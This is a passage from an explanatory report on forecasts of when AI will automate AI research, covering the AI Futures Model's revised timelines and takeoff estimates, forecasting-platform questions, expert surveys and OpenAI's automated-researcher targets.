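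The AI Futures Model estimates the dates of TED-AI and ASI from AI's skill at AI research, without simulating how AI learns law or accounting. The forecasters call this conversion very rough.

### Coding, experiments and taste

In the new model, software research has three main inputs: coding labour, experiment compute and research taste. More coding labour lets a company run experiments faster, as long as it has enough compute. Better taste lets it learn more from each experiment. *AI 2027*'s forecast of when the SC would arrive had included only labour.

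The same formulas apply throughout the simulation, but the forecasters divide it into three stages because different inputs matter at different times.

1. **Up to the AC.** The forecasters start from METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and guess what horizon an AC would need. They use this to set the effective compute that an AC requires. The simulation then works out how quickly effective compute grows, allowing for slower growth in chips and hiring and for AI's own help with research.
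2. **From AC to SAR.** The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste already is when the AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves.
3. **After the SAR.** People no longer contribute to the research. Better coding helps less and less because experiment compute is scarce, so most of the further acceleration has to come from taste.

The forecasters think the time horizon will grow faster than exponentially. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its horizon must at some point become infinite. A horizon that doubles at a fixed interval never does, so the doubling time has to shrink.

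Kokotajlo quickly checked whether the model's forecasts for coding and research taste were consistent. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model forecasts that AI will make individual coders about ten times faster in May 2030, and that by then it will have the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company. Kokotajlo thought that sounded about right, but this was a judgement about two guesses, since nobody had a good way to measure AI's research taste in December 2025.

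### Why the superhuman coder moved to December 2031

To compare the two models, the forecasters also used the new one to date the old milestone. With Lifland's median settings, the *AI 2027* model predicted an SC in January 2027, and the new model predicts one in December 2031. The five-year delay therefore comes from changes in how the model treats research, not from the new definitions.

| Change | Delay |
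|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the SC arrives | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | about 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in the leading company's compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiment compute becomes an input | about 1 year |

The largest change corrects two mistakes about early automation. One was that the old model ignored diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, the rate of software progress also doubled permanently.

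Suppose instead that software efficiency doubles 1.2 times whenever cumulative research doubles (r = 1.2), and that human research effort grows steadily. Permanently doubling that effort eventually makes cumulative research twice what it would have been, which puts software 1.2 doublings ahead. If efficiency normally triples every year, that lead is about nine months. In the old model, the lead grew by a full year every year.

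The old model's other mistake was to assign AI halfway between the AI of 2025 and the SC far too much of the SC's effect on research. About half of this overestimate came from the error in the code, and the rest from an overly optimistic interpolation method.

The year that comes from experiment compute results directly from moving the boundary. The SC does the same work in both forecasts, but in the old one the company could turn extra labour into progress without running extra experiments. Once the model includes those experiments, AI that only writes code faster speeds progress toward the SC less.

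The switch to a weaker milestone has the opposite effect. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a median of late 2030 for the AC, about a year earlier than for the SC, although the two figures are calculated slightly differently. Lifland then moved the AC date later, to 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for training data that might be hard to collect.

The model's dates also depend heavily on its assumption about how time horizons grow. With a plain exponential trend, Kokotajlo's date for the AC moves five years later, to 2034. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that a single parameter, for how much easier each doubling of the horizon gets, can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative is simpler because it doesn't separate taste from engineering, but its author regards it as a forecast of when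 automation arrives, not of what happens afterwards. The AI Futures Model can attempt both because it tracks taste separately.

### From faster doublings to slower ones

The new model also gives a slower median takeoff. The difference shows up in b, the length of each doubling as a fraction of the one before. Forethought defines b for doublings of software efficiency, while the AI Futures Project defines it for doublings of the progress multiplier. Under both definitions, progress speeds up when b is below 1.

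For *AI 2027*, b is between 0.64 and 0.78, based on the scenario's own numbers. Between the SAR and the SIAR, the multiplier rises tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, while cumulative research grows from about 15 human-only years to 34, or 1.2 doublings. The ratio of multiplier doublings to research doublings is about 2.8, and the forecasters' exact figure of 2.77 gives a b of 0.64. Between the SIAR and ASI, the multiplier rises eightfold while cumulative research grows to about 129 years, so the ratio is 1.56 and b is 0.78.

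The new model's median b is about 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves. The AI Futures Project calculates it from three estimates:

- how much more the best researcher learns from each experiment than the median researcher does
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly new ideas become harder to find

The forecasters attribute most of the difference from *AI 2027* to the second estimate. *AI 2027* had worked backwards from a guess about how many years people alone would need to get from an SC to an SAR. The new estimate is based on how quickly AI had moved from the level of ordinary people to the level of the best people on a variety of measures. This is better evidence than the guess, but using it means assuming that AI will move through the human range in research taste at a similar speed.

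The simulations vary widely around the median. Doublings get faster from taste alone in 38% of them, and 17% are at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*. Early dates and fast takeoffs tend to go together, partly because the forecasters assumed that AI that learns to code quickly will probably acquire taste quickly. Among the simulations that reach an SC in 2027, 35% have a b below the old model's median. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the link between early dates and fast takeoffs was right, because if the AC arrives late, companies will have built up enormous amounts of compute by then, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

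### Chips that grow without AI's help

*AI 2027* held the company's compute fixed during the takeoff. The new model lets it grow, so a takeoff that would stall on software alone can still reach superintelligence as more chips arrive. With Lifland's settings, half the simulations go from AC to ASI within about five years, although most of them have a b above 1. The old model produced more takeoffs that were either very fast or very slow.

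In the AI Futures Model, the growth in chips follows rates that the forecasters chose in advance. AI in the model doesn't design better chips, build them faster or enlarge the economy that pays for them. Lifland thinks these effects take longer than those of software research, but that a year might be enough for them to matter.

Lifland corrected for this by hand, raising the model's probability of superintelligence within three years of the AC from 43% to 60%. The probability within one year rose only from 26% to 30%. Automated chip production accounts for much of the larger adjustment. Lifland also expected companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute, another effect the model omits.

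Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, later made a cruder correction. Halstead randomly assigned each simulated takeoff a maximum length of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, and also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case some research steps have to happen one after another. Halstead's and Lifland's adjustments are guesses about the size of the missing effect, but both make the longest takeoffs less likely.

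### April and August 2026

The forecasters began revising their dates every few months. The table gives each forecaster's own median for the AC.

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid 2028 | November 2027 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid 2030 | January 2030 |

Most of the April change came from faster growth in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need, though he kept the definition of an AC the same. He had expected it to need an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced that to one year. At a steady doubling every four months, this change alone would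 bring the AC about six months closer.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. This is the main weakness of using time horizons to estimate when the AC will arrive. In August they added two other ways to estimate this, coding uplift and revenue.

Coding uplift is closer to the definition. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the forecasters track how much it exceeds 1 and assume that this excess grows exponentially. The time left before the AC is then

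months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, an uplift of 20 at the AC, and a doubling time of five months for the excess of uplift over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the AC in May 2028. The table shows how the date moves when one of the three estimates changes.

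| Changed estimate | Date of AC |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| AC needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | May 2029 |

The full model's median uplift at the AC is 32, and using that figure delays the date by less than four months. The method's advantage is that even a large disagreement about the threshold changes the date little. Disagreement about present uplift matters more, and the evidence on it is poor. Anthropic's staff reported an average of about 4 in April, while a METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who rely on AI were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo chose 2 after weighing these figures and a private estimate from Greenblatt of 1.7 for research labour as a whole.

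In the full model's version of this method, uplift can accelerate as AI takes over more coding tasks and speeds up research. This partly explains why Kokotajlo's final median was half a year earlier than the simple formula gives.

For the revenue method, the forecasters noticed that the leading AI company's annual revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index. They guessed how much the company would earn when it had an AC, then worked out the capability needed to reach that revenue. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, competition and how much compute a company sets aside for customers, so it tracks coding ability less closely than uplift does.

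All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without working out what they implied, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing inputs for it. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. The agreement is some evidence for the dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods.

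In August the forecasters also added to their model the time a company needs to train a new AI. Earlier versions assumed that a better algorithm improved AI as soon as someone discovered it, but in practice the company has to use it in a training run first. This change made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

To check the original scenario's dates, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared its quantitative predictions with events. They found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, the AC would arrive in mid 2027. The comparison mixes benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other measures. The measure closest to automated research, AI's effect on the speed of software research, was far behind the others, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping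 when the scenario began.

### The November forecast

Three months later, that measure was ahead of the scenario. After studying Anthropic for eleven weeks, METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's work alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

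This is an estimate of overall acceleration, so it is more impressive than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity. Under Greenblatt's equation, a company whose experiment compute grows at the usual rate needs its staff to work about 3.7 times faster to reach that acceleration.

According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the AI Futures Project adjusted its model to reproduce the main trends in *AI 2027* and found that the scenario reaches the same speed in about April 2027. Anthropic was five months ahead of the fictional OpenBrain by this measure, although the world had been well behind the scenario in the broader comparison in August.

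Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. Their individual estimates of the chance of a TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, had given only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029.

The forecasters described an SAR as AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their description of the AC makes the same comparison with engineers instead of scientists. They estimated in several ways when an SAR would arrive.

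| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported | mid 2028 |
| Extend the rising levels of automation across Anthropic's tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software-only explosion | some time in 2027 |
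| Keep only AI Futures Model simulations that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All but the last two of these methods extend recent trends without letting further automation speed them up, which is a reason to expect the SAR sooner than they predict. But most of them depend on data from one company. The company's staff may overstate their own productivity, and the automation levels come from Claude's ratings of its own work. The agreement of several methods on 2027 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

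For the last method, the forecasters took thousands of simulated futures with different settings, discarded those in which AI wasn't yet speeding up progress by about 1.7 times, and looked at when the rest reached an SAR. In a typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company by September 2026, so it had much less left to learn.

They then also required the simulations to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, which moved the date later. Most simulations that reach 1.7 in November start below 1.2 in May and grow faster, so fitting both estimates leaves the simulations with slower growth.

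Few of the model's simulations pass the filter. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% had AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. A rough calculation shows why. In August, Kokotajlo estimated a coding uplift of 2, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months, which would bring it to about 2.5 by November. If all of the staff's work, not only coding, went 2.5 times faster, Greenblatt's equation would give an overall acceleration of about 1.4. Reaching 1.7 would require AI to be much more useful, the compute bottleneck to be weaker or research taste to be better than the forecasters had expected.

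They looked for the cause in the model's parameters and structure but came to no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates is how the model treats coding by AI that is close to being an AC. The cause affects the forecast. If coding help simply arrived early, research taste might still lag and delay the SAR, but if taste is already high, the SAR is close.

There was some evidence that AI had high research taste. In August, Halstead cited early results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers, but many of the decisions researchers make are harder to check.

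The filter also depends on the figure of 1.7 being correct. METR would not have been surprised if progress at Anthropic had sped up by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If 80% of the increase still came from AI, the correct figure could be as low as 1.2 or as high as 2.6. A figure of 1.2 would hardly have been surprising under the August model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't narrow the range much.

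### Is the extra speed AI's doing?

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the share of the acceleration credited to AI is probably too high. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. Under Greenblatt's equation, if Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its past trend would predict, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli considers above-trend growth in experiment compute extremely likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments.

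The cause of the speedup also affects the forecast. If AI's work accounts for most of it, better AI will produce a larger speedup, which can in turn lead to better AI. If it comes mostly from giving experiments a larger share of the chips, it lasts only as long as the company can keep finding more chips for them. In the AI Futures Model, the forecasters set the growth of experiment compute in advance, so any gain from faster growth than they assumed looks like AI's contribution.

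Tadepalli also doubts the productivity gains that staff report. Tadepalli had earlier explained Anthropic's acceleration by assuming that AI made researchers seven times faster, but now notes that this would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. Tadepalli thinks few of those researchers would accept that trade. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep using the best AI instead of GPT-5.2. From that answer, Tadepalli calculates that researchers are only about 1.3 times faster, enough for an overall acceleration of 1.10 to 1.12.

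That figure is probably too low for this purpose. OpenAI's question compared new AI with GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out the help GPT-5.2 already gave researchers. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be slightly higher than 1.12.

### From AI researcher to expert at everything

The TED-AI forecast faces a separate objection. METR's evidence concerns AI research, and the AI Futures Model treats the rest of the way to TED-AI as more of the same kind of progress. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slow progress usually dispute this step. The METR report doesn't address their objection. An AI that could replace every researcher at Anthropic might still need data from hospitals, courtrooms or factories to match the experts there, and faster AI research might not make that data much easier to collect.

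In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects the step from an SAR to a TED-AI to be short, because a company with an SAR can use it to build better AI. Mowshowitz is less confident about when an SAR will arrive, and puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But Mowshowitz would be surprised if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed development.

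The dispute is about whether skill at AI research is enough to produce skill at everything else. The AI Futures Project has always counted data collection as a possible bottleneck, but its model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. This assumption is easier to defend for coding, where AI can generate problems and check its own answers, than for jobs where useful information is private or takes years to appear. It has little effect on the forecast of an SAR in 2027 but a large effect on that of a TED-AI before 2028.

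## Questions on forecasting platforms and in expert surveys

The AI Futures Project can redefine its milestones whenever it replaces its model, but people who post questions on public forecasting platforms have less freedom. Strangers will bet on the answer, so the author has to settle beforehand what counts, who decides and on what evidence, and when the question closes. Automated AI research is hard to describe in a form that strangers can check, so most authors ask about something close to it.

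Metaculus and Manifold host questions about automated AI research. Metaculus collects probabilities or ranges of dates from forecasters and combines them. On Manifold, anyone can open a market where traders bet play money, and the person who opened it usually decides how it resolves.

### Twenty papers and three judges

Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* has the criteria that cover the most research work. Three judges will read the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026 and decide whether an AI agent carried out each project from a single high-level goal, including the literature review, hypothesis, experiments and write-up. A person may approve, reject or lightly redirect the work, but their whole contribution must fit into fewer than ten short instructions. The market resolves Yes if at least ten papers pass. In about March 2026, traders put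 the chance at 11%. The market's creator has a $1,000 side bet on No.

These criteria cover most of Epoch's six groups of tasks, but not deciding which projects should get people and chips. They also don't include speed, so a company whose researchers corrected their agents every few minutes would count towards No even if it got four times as much done.

Published papers also give a delayed view, because research that appears in December usually began months earlier and companies keep much of their best work private. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises the same problem for Anthropic's own forecast, noting that outsiders may recognise automation late if a company doesn't release its strongest AI. But the market could resolve Yes early if agents became good at self-contained projects that make impressive papers while people still ran the main training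 runs.

Manifold's *When will AI be better than humans at AI research?* sets a lower bar for quality. The AI has to do everything a current researcher does, including thinking of ideas, brainstorming with coworkers and reviewing code, but it only has to beat the average researcher working without AI. *AI 2027* compared its superhuman AI researcher with a company's best. Success in one field, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks), is enough for the Manifold question.

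The question's creator told a trader on Manifold that the question was basically equivalent to asking when AGI that works through text will arrive. That assumes AI improves evenly across skills, but an AI could beat the average interpretability researcher well before any company trusted it to design a new model. The word "everything" could also delay a Yes resolution, because an AI that was bad at brainstorming with colleagues would not qualify even if it had made most of them unnecessary.

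### Betting on AI 2027

The Manifold market *As predicted by AI 2027, will AI surpass all living humans* has a deadline of January 2027 and is modeled on the scenario's superhuman coder. It resolves Yes only if an AI agent can replace any human developer in all of that person's technical work, including software architecture, setting priorities and fixing live systems. Work specific to AI research is exempt. This exemption removes the part of the milestone that drives the takeoff, because the scenario's coder matters for what it does inside an AI company. One trader expected the market to resolve Yes without a software intelligence explosion, which is quite possible under these rules.

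In June 2025, *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a Metaculus question series on the AI 2027 scenario. The AI Futures team helped with the questions, which cover AI capabilities, the race between the United States and China, and government oversight. Separate questions are easier to check than the whole scenario, but a forecaster can answer most of them correctly and still be wrong about whether AI research speeds itself up.

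Even when a question's criteria are clear, someone has to judge whether they have been met. In a dispute on Manifold about entry-level AI coders, a trader complained that the creator had judged by whether it was useful to give Claude Code a junior developer's workload and then just review the result, which the trader said differed from the written criteria. The creator replied that people had had almost four years to request clarifications.

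Manifold's *AI for AI 1* is about "intern-level" machine-learning engineering. Its creator warns that the resolution will be somewhat subjective, and describes the general idea as a model the creator could use instead of hiring an intern. Traders gave a 75% chance that this would happen before 2026, a forecast that depends on the creator's judgment as well as on the technology.

### General AI as a stand-in

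A broader Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, has far more forecasters, about 1,900. In November 2026 their combined estimate was 15 April 2030.

The question requires a single system to pass four tests, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the criteria. In one, judges try to tell the AI from a person during a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, answer exam questions in many academic subjects and solve programming problems like those in job interviews.

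Current models have little trouble with the exam and the programming problems, so the resolution date depends on the model car and the long conversation, neither of which has much to do with AI research. A company could automate all its researchers, and the question would stay open until somebody connected a system to a robot and publicly ran the tests. A system could also pass all four tests without being able to pick a good experiment. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that resolves the question won't be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI, though only seven people had traded.

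Metaculus also has a question on a weaker kind of general AI. Its tests, as The Decoder describes them, include solving the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system must have all the skills and be able to explain how it works.

The medians have moved a lot in a year. The last column covers *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), a question about the time from weak general AI to superintelligence.

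| Date of forecast | Weak general AI | General AI | Weak general AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | September 2027 | June 2033 | 32.6 months |
| About June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | – |
| Summer 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 28.1 months |
| November 2026 | – | April 2030 | – |

In about June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus still expected general AI in 2033. Within a few months, their estimate moved more than two years earlier.

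Part of the movement may come from the forecasts described in the earlier sections. The Metaculus page lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the key factors that users have added to the question. If Metaculus users are influenced by these forecasts, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found that all five expert groups it reviewed had moved their dates earlier in recent years, and judged none of the forecasts especially reliable.

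The 28.1-month wait resembles a takeoff forecast but is measured between unusual milestones. The first is AI that can pass an entrance exam and play an old video game. The second is AI that can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them, directly or by designing machines for the job. Automated AI research would probably arrive somewhere between the two, but the forecast doesn't show when. The forecasters were very unsure, with a range from 8 months to nearly ten years.

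The answers don't fit together well either. In the summer figures on Metaculus, adding the median wait of 28 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Yet any such superintelligence would easily pass the general AI tests. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and only 357 people answered the question about the wait, so they may be the users who expect fast progress.

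Small markets can be worse. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* covers a move from AGI to a superintelligence that transforms society within six months. Traders gave it a 1.3% chance before 2025, 1.2% before 2026 and 20% before 2030. The 2026 figure should be at least as high as the 2025 figure, because anything that happens before 2025 also happens before 2026.

### Scores, announcements and speed

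A question can avoid much of the argument about judges by relying on a benchmark. Manifold's *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* uses RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks that METR also gave to human experts. The AI may not spend more on compute than a person would be paid to get the same result, which stops it from winning by brute force. The result is clear, but each task comes with a score to improve, so the AI never has to decide what is worth working on. The market can therefore resolve long before AI can run a research programme.

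A company's researchers can write tests closer to their own work, but the company then controls the evidence. OpenAI's benchmark OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of problems that delayed the company's own projects. The median trader in Manifold's market *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* expected a best score of just under 40%. If OpenAI publishes no results in 2026, the market resolves as ambiguous.

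Other questions depend on what a company announces. Manifold's *Autonomous AI-Led Training Runs at Frontier Labs by 2028* (2026) resolves Yes if OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind officially states by the end of 2027 that an AI agent autonomously started and managed a training run costing more than $10 million. A company could use agents this way for months without announcing it. People at the company could also still be choosing every experiment, since launching and watching a run falls into only one of Epoch's six groups.

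A developer's announcement doesn't always settle a forecasting question. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) gave only a 43% chance that this announcement met the terms of a question that required the system to be "autonomous". FutureSearch also gave about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its own thresholds for automated machine-learning research by the end of 2027.

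The remaining option is to measure the speed of AI progress. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* expected the length of tasks AI can complete to double every 3.5 to 4 months. Speed is closer to what takeoff forecasters care about than any single score. But bigger training runs also speed up progress, so a fast year doesn't show that AI did the research.

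### A tripling by 2029

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to ask a careful question about speed in a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting. They asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be at least three times the earlier pace.

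The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow faster, and expected any speedup to come mostly from post-training.

The deadline makes this condition harder to meet, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. If progress in 2027 were no faster than the old average, progress in 2028 would have to be five times that average to bring the two-year total up to six years' worth. If progress in 2027 were twice the old average, roughly METR's later estimate for Anthropic, progress in 2028 would still have to be four times the average. An intelligence explosion that began in late 2028 could easily come too late to meet the condition.

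Effective compute is also hard to observe. The study defines its growth between two models as the extra compute a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. A hypothetical panel of experts would decide whether two very different models are equally good by judging their economic value. This is a sensible way to include reasoning models, which older measures miss, but a real panel might take a long time to agree.

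The forecasters then reconsidered the probability under several hypothetical results. When asked to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median from 8% to 18%, while the experts' median barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. METR takes this as evidence that such a result would settle most of the disagreement, and it would, because the superforecasters would move close to the experts. Both groups would still think a tripling unlikely, so even people who expect AI to do good research may doubt that it will triple the pace of progress by 2029.

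AI beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks made little difference to the forecasts, because many participants already expected this by 2027. A panel agreeing that AI could replace human researchers had a larger effect, leading the experts to think a tripling more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

Participants also read more into the tripling than its definition states. The experts generally took it to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split. The two groups still disagreed widely about its possible consequences, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. METR calls the results suggestive, which is fair given that there were 18 participants. Only five of the eight experts had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning.

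### A panel that can't keep up

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public. In November and December 2025 it devoted a wave to AI research and development, which it describes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The reported questions were about a coding benchmark, the hiring of junior staff, company valuations per employee and data centres, and none was about who does the research.

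The median expert expected the best score on the benchmark's hardest problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems at that point, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump in ability was therefore much smaller than the forecast error suggests, and a single benchmark is weak evidence about automated research.

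The panel answered questions about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much as human labour. A footnote in the same article instead sets the standard as beating top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

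The median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and each group's median probability of that was 80%. Counting the other 20% as "later or never" would move the experts' median to the late 2050s. The institute did not ask the panel for a date for automated AI research. That date could have been decades earlier, because AI research is only one of the occupations this definition covers.

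The forecasters predicted when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, so their answers depend on their colleagues' future opinions as well as on AI. This format had already caused confusion in an earlier report, which the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct. The report's 23% looked like the probability of rapid AI progress, but it was the share of panelists whom forecasters expected to choose the "rapid" description later.

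The panel's short-term forecasts quickly became outdated. The median expert expected AI to have an 80% chance of completing eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. They predicted 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively for the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo was using, AI would reach eight hours in less than six months.

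### Sixty-nine years between two wordings

The largest effect of a definition appears within a single survey of researchers. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median date was 2047. They also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, again meaning that machines could do the work better and more cheaply, and the median date was 2116.

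An occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. The researchers may have taken "every task" to mean problems like those they train models on, and "every occupation" to include surgeons, plumbers and the arrangements that surround a job. The 69-year difference between the two dates is larger than most disagreements between the takeoff models.

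Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a probability or a date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes huge differences between the two within the same survey. People who gave the probability of a milestone by a certain year tended to imply later dates than people who gave the year in which it would reach a certain probability. METR's pilot used a fixed deadline, while the expert panel and Metaculus collected dates, so the form of the question may explain some of the gap between the 8% and April 2030 forecasts.

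## OpenAI's research intern and automated AI researcher

Unlike a forecasting platform, a company can set itself a target before defining its terms. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described these goals as the core thrust of OpenAI's research, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a post the next day, which Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *automated research*, Altman added that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and that OpenAI "may totally fail" to reach these goals.

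On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Someone has to choose the question and decide what would count as an answer before a task is well defined. In Epoch's six groups, the intern mostly builds, runs and analyzes, while people decide and design. Unlike the superhuman coder of *AI 2027*, the intern doesn't have to reach any particular speed or number of copies. It has no required success rate either, so a system could be described as able to do three-day tasks whether it finishes one in five or nine in ten.

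The terms had also loosened since Altman set the goal. OpenAI did not mention hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its announcement. In March, Heaven (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the company was working towards an "autonomous AI research intern". An intern that works under direction is easier to build than an autonomous one, which is one reason FutureSearch doubted that the announcement met the terms of its forecasting question.

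### The researcher of March 2028

OpenAI and the journalists who cover it have described the second target in several ways:

- October 2025: Altman's post promised "a true automated AI researcher". The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected systems able to do more advanced research than an intern. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the goal to be AI that handles entire research projects autonomously.
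- March 2026: Heaven reported plans for a system of many agents, which Pachocki pictured as "a whole research lab in a data center".
- 6 September 2026: OpenAI said it wanted a researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.
- 8 September 2026: Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision.
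- 21 September 2026: In OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the company listed the automated researcher together with the aim of keeping people in the self-improvement loop.

These versions differ on who chooses the questions. Harvey and Kahn were paraphrasing, and OpenAI's own sentence about supervision could describe a system that works on questions people choose or one that chooses its own. The first might not go beyond level 4 on Epoch's scale, where AI does most of a task from a high-level request and a person approves the result. The second would be close to level 5 and would need the research taste of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

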